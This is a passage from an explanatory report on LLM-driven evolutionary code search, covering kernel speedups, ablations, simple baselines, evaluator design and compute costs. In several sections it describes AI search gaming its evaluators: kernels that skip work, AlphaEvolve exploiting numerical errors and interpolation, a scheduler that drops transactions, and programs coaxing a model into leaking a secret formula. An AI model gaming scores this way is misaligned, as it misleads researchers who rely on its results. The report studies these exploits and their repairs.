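The kernel is also specialised for the shapes that Meta uses most. On a much larger shape outside that range, it ran at about half the speed of the image method. Meta therefore falls back to the standard library whenever the generated kernel is slower.

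A kernel's advantage may not carry over to another chip either. Published kernels for 20 single operations from an earlier Sakana AI system, the AI CUDA Engineer, averaged 1.42 times PyTorch's speed on an NVIDIA H100. When Wiedemann and colleagues timed the same kernels on an A6000, the average speed was almost exactly the same as PyTorch's. The researchers also used their own loop to evolve kernels separately for two Intel GPUs, then tested both sets on each GPU. On each, 70% of the kernels evolved for that GPU were faster than their counterparts evolved for the other.

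Even a large speedup in one kernel may save little time overall. Wiedemann and colleagues evolved a kernel for the part of a Llama 3 model that encodes the positions of words, and after ten iterations it ran 7.9 times as fast as the original. The time for one pass through the whole model fell by 8%, from 0.413 to 0.38 seconds. By the same arithmetic as for Gemini, the operation had taken up only about 9% of the original time.

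Most of these groups used language models without training them further. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a model trained to make good single improvements within an evolutionary loop. The paper reports that this model achieved a higher average speedup on KernelBench than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the same kind of loop. The training rewards improvement in a single step, which is still far from rewarding a whole search.

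### Three ways to secure correctness

One way to keep a kernel correct is to let the search change only what can't alter the result. The tiling heuristic is an example, because every tile size gives the same matrix product. A bad proposal can therefore only slow the kernel, provided the fixed part of the kernel works for every tile size the heuristic may choose.

Tile sizes can also change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can cause small rounding differences. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded back to 100, while adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8 and a total of 101. These differences are usually harmless, but two correct kernels may not agree exactly.

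The main drawback is that the loop can search only a small space. A search limited to tile sizes could not have found the fusion that made Meta's convolution faster, because fusion changes the code that does the calculation.

**Testing on sample inputs.** Here the loop can rewrite anything, and the evaluator compares the new kernel's output with that of a trusted version. Novikov and colleagues tested every FlashAttention proposal this way on random inputs. The test is automatic and takes little compute, but it only covers the inputs it tries. Guo and colleagues used five test cases per kernel. If a kernel is wrong on 1% of possible inputs, five random tests will miss the fault about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and 100 tests will miss it about 37% of the time.

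The evaluator must also allow for rounding, but a loose tolerance can let serious errors through. Wiedemann and colleagues point out that KernelBench accepts absolute errors of up to 0.01, so if the right answer is 0.004, a kernel that returns 0 will pass. They used relative error instead, requiring 99% of the output values to be within 1% of the right answer. This rejects the kernel that returns 0, but it allows up to 1% of the values to be wrong by any amount.

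A search loop makes such gaps more dangerous, because a kernel that skips part of the work is often faster and so more likely to be kept. Wiedemann and colleagues cite incorrect kernels that passed their tests with apparent speedups of up to 50 times, a form of evaluator exploitation. They also dropped more than half of KernelBench's tasks, partly because some could be exploited this way.

Stricter tests and better prompts don't always produce faster kernels. With GPT-4.1, Guo and colleagues' variant with the most background in its prompts produced correct kernels in 70% of its proposals, but its median speedup was only 1.20. The variant with the least background was correct 52% of the time and had a median speedup of 1.66. A loop can succeed despite many failures if the evaluator catches them, so the quality of the tests matters more than the share of correct proposals.

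Language models can help check kernels. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes a loop in which models inspect each kernel before the evaluator runs it. This raised the share of correct proposals. The loop's kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, with smaller gains for the calculations used in training. The models can filter out bad proposals, but they can't prove that the rest are correct.

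Human experts confirmed that the final FlashAttention code was correct for all possible inputs, which sample tests could not show. TPU designers reviewed the circuit in the same way. A mistake there would be far more serious because nobody can patch a finished chip. But experts can make mistakes, and they can't review thousands of proposals.

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that two programs always give the same result. This removes the risk that a reviewer overlooks an error, but the proof is only as reliable as its description of the task and the chip, and it has to include a limit on acceptable rounding error. Wiedemann and colleagues list better formal verification as future work, so their results rely on sample tests.

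These checks also differ in when they can run. Changing only safe choices protects every proposal, and sample tests take little enough compute to run on each one. An expert usually sees only the winning kernel, and by then the search may have spent days improving a kernel that was wrong from an early stage.

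## How much of the success is owed to the evolutionary search itself?

A record set by FunSearch or AlphaEvolve could be due to the search algorithm, the language model, the way people formulated the problem, or the amount of computing used. The records alone can't show which mattered most, because every run combined all four. Researchers therefore change one ingredient at a time and keep the others fixed. A test that removes an ingredient is called an ablation.

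Even without evolution, one can call a model many times with the same prompt and keep the best program. Evolutionary search also lets later proposals build on earlier programs, which it chooses using a selection rule. There is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps with hard problems, but much weaker evidence that elaborate selection rules, such as islands and MAP-Elites, help.

### FunSearch with parts removed

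Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on the symmetric admissible set with n = 15 and w = 10, which has 3,003 strings at full size. They ran the complete system and each of the four reduced versions five times.

| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | Nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | The model couldn't combine two earlier programs | 1 of 5 |
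| One island | All programs evolved in a single population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | Every prompt contained only the starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The program had to put all the strings in order, instead of rating them one by one | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to rank these versions by how often they succeeded. A version that works 40% of the time would fail all five runs in about 8% of cases (0.6⁵). The average size of the sets they found is more informative, and it was highest for the complete system. The skeleton and evolution made the most difference. With a single island, FunSearch still found large sets, but never a full one. The skeleton belongs to the formulation, so one of the two most important parts was a human decision about what the model should write.

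The researchers then replaced the language model with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. FunSearch found no full set in five runs, but its best sets were still large enough to improve on the earlier lower bound for the growth of cap sets. When the researchers used random mutations instead of a model, the search stayed at least 240 strings short of a full set, even after more than 50 million programs. They had tuned the mutation rules to make it possible to reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and they kept having to add operations by hand that a language model learns in training.

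Even so, random mutation did better than the researchers expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the evolution around it. A set 240 strings short of full size still has 92% of the strings.

A better model didn't help FunSearch beyond a certain point. Novikov and colleagues list "no benefit from larger" models as typical of FunSearch, whereas AlphaEvolve improves with the strongest models available. One likely reason is that FunSearch's short prompts give a stronger model little extra information to use.

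Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared FunSearch with a conventional solver, which looks for a set that satisfies a list of logical constraints. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. Without hints, the solver found a full admissible set for only the smallest of five sizes, while FunSearch found one for four. FunSearch failed on the largest size until the researchers restricted it to symmetric sets. The search algorithm stayed the same, so its success on that size was due to the restriction.

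### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs for each setting.

| Part removed | What the reduced version did | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both tasks |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompts | Both tasks |
| Larger models | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |
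| Full-file evolution | Changed only the loss function, which measures the error | Matrix multiplication |
| Prompt evolution | Stopped evolving the model's own instructions | Matrix multiplication |

Novikov and colleagues report that every part contributed significantly. Their tests cover the search algorithm, the model and the formulation, so this is evidence that all three matter. But they published only averaged curves, plotted against a fraction of a compute budget whose size they don't give. Readers can't tell how many of the matrix multiplication records AlphaEvolve would have lost without evolution, or whether a larger budget would have made up for a missing part.

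The version without evolution also has the extremely hard task of turning a crude program into a finished one in a single proposal. The program behind the 48-multiplication result took 15 successive changes. The failure of the version without evolution shows that a search needs to accumulate changes, but not that AlphaEvolve needs its particular database, because Novikov and colleagues didn't test a version that builds on earlier programs chosen at random.

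### Two baselines without score-based selection

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods with the open system ShinkaEvolve rather than AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public.

Their first baseline is independent sampling. It sends the model the same prompt again and again, runs all the programs and keeps the best.

The other baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, works in rounds of 20 programs. From the second round on, it picks three programs at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully in the previous round, and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. This is still a search loop, but a very simple one. It has three settings of its own, whereas a system like ShinkaEvolve has tens.

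The comparison used nine problems from AlphaEvolve's mathematical work and allowed each method $20 of model calls per problem. For ShinkaEvolve, this paid for 500 to 800 proposals. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
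| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
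| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The baselines also took only one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they are easier to run in parallel.

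These counts include two problems on which ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value. ShinkaEvolve, in turn, matched or beat independent sampling on seven problems and sequential sampling on five. The results therefore support the title's description of the baselines as "competitive", but they don't show that evolution is useless. Sequential sampling did better overall than independent sampling, which is further evidence that building on earlier programs helps.

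The authors have no obvious reason to be unfair to ShinkaEvolve. One of them, Risi, works at Sakana AI, which built it, and a ShinkaEvolve developer helped with the runs. They also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with the baselines at its defaults.

The prompt mattered a great deal. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice to put larger circles near the centre, and the names of suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. This is a small test, but it undermines comparisons in which each system uses its own prompt, because a loop can appear to need fewer proposals when its developers have just given the model better advice.

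### One change of formulation that helped every method

The uncertainty inequality shows why different methods can reach the same answer. In AlphaEvolve's original formulation, a candidate function is a weighted sum of four Hermite polynomials, multiplied by a bell curve, and the search chooses only the weights. Once a method has found the best weights, a better search can't improve the result. The best weights anyone found gave 0.3521.

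Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials instead of four. The new family includes every function in the old one, since the four extra weights can be set to zero, so the best possible result can't be worse. They also rescaled the polynomials, because in the original version the highest-degree one would have a leading coefficient of 2²⁸, or about 268 million, and numbers that large cause rounding problems.

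With this formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The improvement from 0.3521 is about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's earlier gain from searching the old family, which went from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The result wasn't a new record, since mathematicians already had better bounds from other constructions, but it shows the effect of the formulation clearly because a few lines written by a person helped all three methods equally.

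Gideoni and colleagues conclude that finding a good search space is the main difficulty in this kind of work, and that experts still do it by hand. AlphaEvolve gives this some support, since it too relied on mathematicians' advice about how to formulate problems. But formulation can't explain everything, because on the same kissing number problem ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and AlphaEvolve reached 593.

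### Agent scaffolds and Kaggle competitions

Gideoni and colleagues next tested the methods on designing agent scaffolds, a task where the scores are unreliable. An agent scaffold is a program that organises several calls to a language model to answer a question. For example, it might ask for five answers and return the most common one. The scaffolds had to answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, with at most ten model calls per question. The methods selected the scaffolds that scored best on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested those scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

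On the 2025 questions, every scaffold found by search did worse than a hand-written majority vote. This happened because the search used so few questions. It evaluated each scaffold only three times on 30 questions, and a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a scaffold could win by luck.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that for a typical scaffold, it would take more than 60 evaluations of each question to reduce the standard deviation of the score to half a percentage point. Since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, three evaluations leave it at about 2.2 points (0.5 × √20). If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds with three evaluations per question, the winner will look about five points better than it is, and a longer search increases this error.

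The winning scaffolds' scores on the 2024 questions also fell when the researchers evaluated each scaffold ten times. ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling showed no clear difference, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of doing better in a given comparison. Retesting promising scaffolds on more attempts helped more than any change of search method. With retesting, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, though not better.

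The third test used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a dataset. Each method had 24 hours per competition and one graphics processor. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, on six of the ten. It scored well enough for a silver medal or better in five, compared with three for AIDE. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on three according to the paper, though the printed scores show only two.

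A first attempt at a Kaggle program almost never runs, because the datasets contain surprises that the task description leaves out. Gideoni and colleagues therefore added a step to the baselines in which the model repeatedly corrects its program until it works. Feedback from running the code was thus essential, but the baselines didn't need a sophisticated selection rule. AIDE is also simpler than many other search systems, so this comparison provides less evidence about elaborate loops than the mathematical one does.

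### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does worse if every proposal starts from the same program. Gideoni and colleagues found that a loop can often work without a careful choice of parent programs. Both can be true, because a method can build on earlier work with almost no selection, as sequential sampling does.

The difficulty of the problem matters too. On the uncertainty inequality and the distance problem, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value, so we can't tell from them which search is better. On the kissing number, which is harder, the baselines fell 155 spheres short of AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve's ablations showed a clear benefit from evolution on the same type of problem.

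But the gap of 155 doesn't measure what evolution contributes, because AlphaEvolve had other advantages. Its budget is unknown but was probably far above $20, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge. For many problems, it also gave each new program the best object found so far and up to 1,000 seconds to improve it. Sequential sampling passed on only code and scores, independent sampling passed on nothing, and programs in both had five minutes. Passing on the object could account for part of AlphaEvolve's lead, and a very simple loop could also pass it on.

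A later result suggests that the kissing number problem is weaker evidence for complex evolution than it seemed. *ExpEvolve* (2026) reports that sequential sampling reached 582 in every run when its 200 proposals were divided 10 × 20, but averaged only 413 when they were divided 20 × 10. ShinkaEvolve averaged 462, with large differences between runs. Changing how the simple method divided its proposals therefore affected the score more than switching from either version to ShinkaEvolve.

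The main weakness of Gideoni and colleagues' comparison is that they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. One lucky or unlucky run could change several entries in their table. They also count wins regardless of size, because a difference in the fourth decimal place can be important near a record and meaningless elsewhere.

### Comparisons with repeated runs

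In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a single run can be. They ran each of three search strategies 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run and the same small model throughout. The strategies were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which changes its own selection rule during the search; and AdaEvolve, which adapts as it runs.

On Cloudcast, the task of copying data between cloud regions, EvoX came last when the researchers considered one run and first when they took the best of 40. OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. Both rankings are valid, since a strategy with very uneven results may be the best choice for someone who can run it 40 times, even though it is a poor choice for a single run.

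Extra runs also improve the result without any change to the algorithm. On circle packing, OpenEvolve's expected score rose from 2.547 for one run to 2.623 for the best of 40. When a paper reports the best of many runs, the score therefore partly reflects the number of runs. The best way to divide proposals among runs also varied. On a task to schedule requests to language models, with about 800 proposals available, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones.

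More computing can also uncover flaws in the evaluator. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled only one of the 100 transactions, and the evaluator did not check for the missing ones. Two of the 40 runs found this flaw.

Oved and colleagues include sampling without evolution only for reference, so their results mostly compare one loop with another. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolution with prompting alone more directly. The task is to write small programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between different kinds of traffic. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same model and evaluator. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving. The test covers only one task and one fairly small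 model, but much of the field lacks controlled comparisons like this. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which was compared with a random search given an equal budget.

Loop design can also matter. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with three other loops on eight tasks. They used two Gemini models, matched the cost of the model calls and ran everything five times. TurboEvolve had the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. On one GPU kernel, it scored 3.47 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 1.89 for OpenEvolve. These results contradict any general claim that all loops reach the same ceiling on a given budget, although some caution is warranted because the developers were testing their own system.

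Much of TurboEvolve's advantage may come from asking the model for several different programs in one call, rather than from selection. When Yang and colleagues made a separate call for each program on the uncertainty inequality, the average result worsened from 0.331 to 0.347, even though both versions tested about 800 programs. A model that writes several programs together can make them different from one another, which it can't do when each call starts afresh.

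The language model often matters more than the search loop. On the same inequality, OpenEvolve's best result improved from 0.358 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.334 with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Switching from OpenEvolve to TurboEvolve with the older model improved it to 0.352, about a quarter as much. But OpenEvolve did worse with the newer model on the second autocorrelation inequality.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) is broader, covering 47 engineering tasks. When both models used OpenEvolve, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the open model gpt-oss-120b on 30 tasks and lost on 13. With ShinkaEvolve, it won on 29 and lost on 13. Opus's typical improvement was about the same with either loop, while gpt-oss-120b did noticeably better with ShinkaEvolve. The choice of loop also made a clear difference in *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which tests a new loop with the fairly small model Qwen3-32B. A good loop may compensate for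 a weaker model, but two comparisons are not enough to establish that.

Records of individual searches suggest that long evolution contributes less than the total number of proposals implies. In *Frontier-Eng*, 89% to 99% of the improvement with these two loops came in the first quarter of the run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that the chain of changes from the starting program to the best one is usually short, so most proposals lie on branches that contribute nothing to the final result. In the same paper's tests on mathematical problems, taking one program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings with a standard automatic method often matched or beat the run's final result. Apparently, the early proposals supplied the useful ideas, and much of the later search was numerical tuning that doesn't need a language model.

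### Ten records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports that a loop of about 400 lines of Python found ten new records for packing circles in a square, again scored by the sum of the circles' radii. The records are for numbers of circles between 101 and 114, and they improve on the earlier ones by 2.4% to 5.4%. Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998, accepted all ten.

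The system keeps one best program, a table of scores and short notes on the last 12 ideas, but no program database. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 writes a complete new program, which replaces the old one if its total score is higher. A separate checker confirms that no circles overlap. The run took 15 rounds, including the starting program, and about eight hours on a home computer. Using the model cost $27.72.

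Sander's own results show that the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model made any proposals, so beating them is not strong evidence that a good model makes evolution unnecessary. That program uses conventional numerical optimisation. It starts from many arrangements, moves the circles to reduce overlaps, and then calculates the best radii for the resulting positions.

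The model's proposals improved the packings further, raising the total for all 12 sizes tested from 59.39 to 59.98 over the whole run, a gain of 0.59. The ten final packings together exceed the old records by 2.59, so the loop can account for at most about 23% of that margin, and the starting program accounts for the rest. The loop gained 0.57 in the first $4.96 of spending and only 0.02 in the remaining $22.76.

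Sander doesn't report how well the starting program would have done if it had also run for eight hours, so some of that 23% may also be due to computing time. The model suggested sensible methods, such as starting from a hexagonal pattern, but without that comparison nobody can say how much they helped.

The choice of problem probably explains most of the success. An ordinary solver could beat all ten records on the first attempt, which suggests that few people had worked hard on those sizes. The other two sizes were 26 and 32 circles, and 26 is a standard test for systems like AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. On these two, Sander's loop matched the records or came within a millionth of them, but didn't beat them.

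## How much of AI research can an automatic evaluator score?

A circle packing is easy to score, because a short program can check that no circles overlap and add up their radii. Most AI research is harder. To find out whether a new training method beats an old one, someone has to train a model with each and decide which differences between the two models matter. A search loop can take over this kind of work only if the evaluator meets five requirements:

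- It runs without human judgement.
- It costs little enough to run thousands of times.
- It is graded, so a candidate that gets closer to the goal scores higher even if it doesn't reach it.
- It is faithful to the real aim, so a higher score means a more useful candidate.
- It is hard to exploit, so a candidate can't score well through a flaw in the code.

An evaluator can be unfaithful even if it has no errors. The evaluator used to find FunSearch's Weibull rule counted bins correctly, but the rule did badly on other kinds of items. Programs could exploit the evaluator for transaction scheduling because it didn't check whether they had scheduled all the transactions.

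### Credit for near misses

One problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. An evaluator could score an arrangement by its number of touching pairs, but moving two cylinders closer together without making them touch would not improve the score.

Scoring the distances instead made the search faster and more successful. Two cylinders touch when their central axes are 2 apart, so each pair at distance d adds (2 − d)² to the error. Moving a pair from 2.1 to 2.05 apart cuts its contribution from 0.01 to 0.0025. AlphaEvolve reduced the total error for seven cylinders to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Other mathematicians had already proved that an exact arrangement of seven exists. With eight cylinders, the error got no lower than 0.003.

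Even a yes-or-no question can sometimes have a graded score. Paul Erdős and András Gyárfás asked whether a network in which every point has at least three lines must contain a closed circuit whose length is 4, 8, 16 or another power of 2. Georgiev and colleagues scored each network by a weighted count of these circuits, so a network that scored zero would be a counterexample. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample among networks of up to 40 points. Georgiev and colleagues warn that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles on problems without a score that changes smoothly.

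Many measurements in AI research are graded already. A language model's loss, for instance, falls by small amounts as its predictions improve.

### Seven research tasks against the five requirements

The table applies the requirements to seven kinds of AI research. An architecture is the layout of a neural network, and a data mixture is the share of each kind of text in the training data. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model. The entries are rough judgements, and a clever formulation of a problem could change some of them.

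| Task | Automatic? | Cheap enough? | Graded? | Faithful? | Hard to exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the chip and input shapes tested | Only with strict correctness tests |
| Loss functions | Yes | On small models | Yes | If the gain holds for large models | Yes, if a separate fixed measure scores the trained model |
| Optimizers | Yes | On small models | Yes | If the gain holds for large models and the older optimizer is well tuned | Mostly, if the test data stays hidden |
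| Architectures | Yes | On small models | Yes | Uncertain, because the best layout may depend on size | Mostly, if every candidate gets the same computing budget |
| Data mixtures | Yes | On small models | Yes | Only if the tests resemble the model's later use | No, because a mixture can favour text that resembles the tests |
| Interpretability findings | Partly | Often | Partly | Doubtful, because a good prediction may rest on a wrong explanation | No |
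| Choosing a research question | No | No, because the value may take years to show | No | No agreed measure exists | No, if a language model does the grading |

The row on loss functions shows why the score has to come from outside the code the loop can change. If the evaluator used the error each evolved loss function returns, a function that always returns 0 would get the best score. The evaluator has to train a model with the new function and then test that model with a measure the search can't edit.

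For interpretability, an evaluator might check whether a finding predicts what a model does after someone disables part of it. This catches claims that make wrong predictions, but it doesn't separate important insights from trivial ones among the claims that pass. The choice of research question is even harder to score, because its value depends on what people learn from the answer.

### What 5,000 candidates cost

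Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use 100 compute-hours on each candidate. At that rate, a search of 5,000 candidates takes 500,000 compute-hours, which is 57 years on one machine or three weeks on 1,000 machines.

Mathematical searches usually need far less computing. Georgiev and colleagues gave each evolved program a fixed time to run, so the total computing grows in proportion to the number of model calls. At 100 seconds each, 5,000 programs take only 139 hours in total. Running more programs in parallel saves time but uses more computing overall. In their tests on one inequality, searches with 20 processor threads beat the old record much sooner than searches with two, but needed more model calls.

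The cost of evaluation also affects which language model is cheaper to use overall. On the same inequality, a small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but the large one cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of input text and 30 times as much per unit of output. The cheapest way to beat the record was therefore to run the small model many times, for a few dollars in total. But if each evaluation took 100 compute-hours, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 5,000 would add 500,000 compute-hours, so it would be worth paying much more for a model that needs half as many attempts.

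Full training runs take too much compute for this kind of search. Suppose training a large language model once takes a million chip-hours. This is 10,000 times the allowance of 100 hours, and 5,000 such runs would occupy 100,000 chips for almost six years. Testing candidates in stages helps, but fully training even ten finalists would take ten million chip-hours. The loop has to rely on a proxy, a substitute test that takes less compute. In AI research, this usually means training a much smaller model on less data.

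### Do gains on small tests hold at full size?

A proxy can rank the wrong method first even if its measurements are accurate. A language model's loss often falls roughly as a power of its size. Suppose the loss is 4/N^0.10 with an old training method and 3.6/N^0.08 with a new one, where N is the number of parameters in millions.

| Model size | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 3.18 | 2.99 |
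| 10 billion parameters | 1.59 | 1.72 |

In this invented example, the new method outperforms the old one on models with fewer than about 190 million parameters and does worse on larger ones. A loop that tests only models of 10 million parameters would keep the new method without detecting that it is worse for large models.

AlphaEvolve's contributions to Gemini's training largely avoided this problem. Faster kernels leave what the model learns essentially unchanged, and the evaluator could time them on the real chips with real input shapes. These contributions therefore don't show whether a loop can find better ways for a large model to learn.

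Evidence from other searches is indirect and mixed. FunSearch's bin packing rules beat best fit by a wider margin as the number of items grew, although the items were still of the same kind.

Georgiev and colleagues report a case in which a gain at small scale was misleading. The task was to choose N numbers so that adding them in pairs and multiplying them in pairs both give few different results. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, and N is about the square root of p. A known construction gives about N^1.5 different results. With p about a billion and N about 31,600, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better.

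The researchers analysed the program and concluded that the improvement depended on N being fairly small. The method resembled an older construction for ordinary whole numbers, which produces about N^(2 − c/log log N) results, where c is a constant. The exponent rises towards 2 as N grows, so the construction eventually becomes worse than N^1.5. But log log N is 2.3 when N is 31,600 and still only 5.4 when N is 10¹⁰⁰, so testing somewhat larger sets would hardly have revealed the problem. The researchers recognised it by working out what the program did, which would have been much harder if the search had produced only a list of numbers.

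The choice of test cases also matters. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to cover an n by n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but scored its programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. Because only the score determined which programs were kept, AlphaEvolve found a method that is optimal for perfect squares but unreliable for other sizes.

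Scoring each candidate at several sizes reduces this risk. For geometry problems, Georgiev and colleagues got much better results by running one search across many point counts and dimensions at once. But in AI research, each additional model size makes an already expensive evaluation more expensive. Training results also vary from run to run, so the best of thousands of scores will tend to overstate the winner's gain, as it did with the overfitted agent scaffolds.

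Small tests can also hide real gains, since a method that helps only large models would fail the first stage of a staged evaluation.

### How AlphaEvolve exploited loose evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues saw evaluator exploitation, which they call a "cheating phenomenon", on the first problem they tried, an inequality about integrals. AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score.

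They never repaired that experiment, but they say they would now allow only step functions, with a limit on their height and a fixed width for each step. The calculation could then not miss any fine detail. This setup improved the records on several related problems.

A different flaw appeared in a problem about networks. The edge density of a large network is the share of possible connections that it contains, and the triangle density is the share of possible triangles. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's two densities as a point on a graph, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve's goal was to make this area as small as possible.

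The search soon reached an area smaller than the proven minimum. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them passes through combinations of densities that no network can have. For example, one network has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles, and another has an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9. Halfway between them, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the lowest any network can reach is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the straight lines cut off as much of the true area as possible.

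In every network, removing lines never creates triangles, and adding lines raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. The repaired evaluator assumed the worst values that these facts allow between the points, so in the example it would use 0.222 instead of 0.111. These values are too pessimistic, but AlphaEvolve could now improve its score only by supplying networks that really had fewer triangles. The search then converged to the correct curve.

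The evaluator for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns, was also conservative. The researchers counted only the small cells that could be shown to stay inside the corridor for the whole journey. The best shape has a guaranteed volume of 1.81, although they estimate its true volume at 1.84.

The researchers also tried letting the evolved programs call language models. In a guessing game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to question a cheap model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found ways of phrasing a question that sometimes made the model repeat the formula, and the best programs then specialised in extracting it quickly. The researchers restricted the model to answering yes or no and treated anything else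 as yes. This stopped the leak, but the model still gave many wrong answers.

The researchers noticed the first two exploits because the scores were impossible. In AI research, the best possible score is rarely known. If a flaw in the evaluator inflated a training method's score by 3%, the result would look like an ordinary success.

A stricter second check can catch some of these cases. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues used a fast evaluator with rounded decimals and a slower one with exact fractions. For another, they tested the final results on a finer set of points than the search had used. Rechecking the best result prevents a false claim, but the search that produced it is still wasted.

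### Methods that scored search has found

Outside mathematics and computer systems, scored search has worked on problems where methods can be compared using data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), which tries to write software that maximises a quality measure supplied by the user. ERA combines a language model with tree search, which treats each program as a branching point and chooses which one to develop further.

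Aygün and colleagues report that ERA produced expert-level software for analysing geographical data, predicting neural activity in zebrafish and calculating integrals. It also found a new rule-based forecasting method. They report that ERA reaches expert level when it explores and combines complex research ideas from external sources. The score can show which combination works best, but many of the ideas come from earlier research by people.

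*EVIL Baseline* (2026) reports a smaller search that evolved short programs for three tasks: predicting when events will occur, estimating how often a system switches between states, and filling gaps in a series of measurements. The programs work on new data without further training. They were competitive with leading deep learning models and ran orders of magnitude faster. Each search took minutes and cost less than $1 in model calls.

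This is a good result for the loop, but it also raises doubts about the deep learning models. If a search costing less than a dollar can match these models, earlier researchers may have compared them with weak alternatives. *EVIL Baseline* recommends using these searches to provide a strong, simple method that a complex one has to beat.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments closer to language model development. In one, AI agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. In another, agents looked for better ways to use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and improved on a limited human baseline. A third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects among them by their scores on programming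 tests. These systems use agents instead of AlphaEvolve's single model calls, but they also rely on an automatic score to decide what counts as an improvement.

### Two research questions without a score

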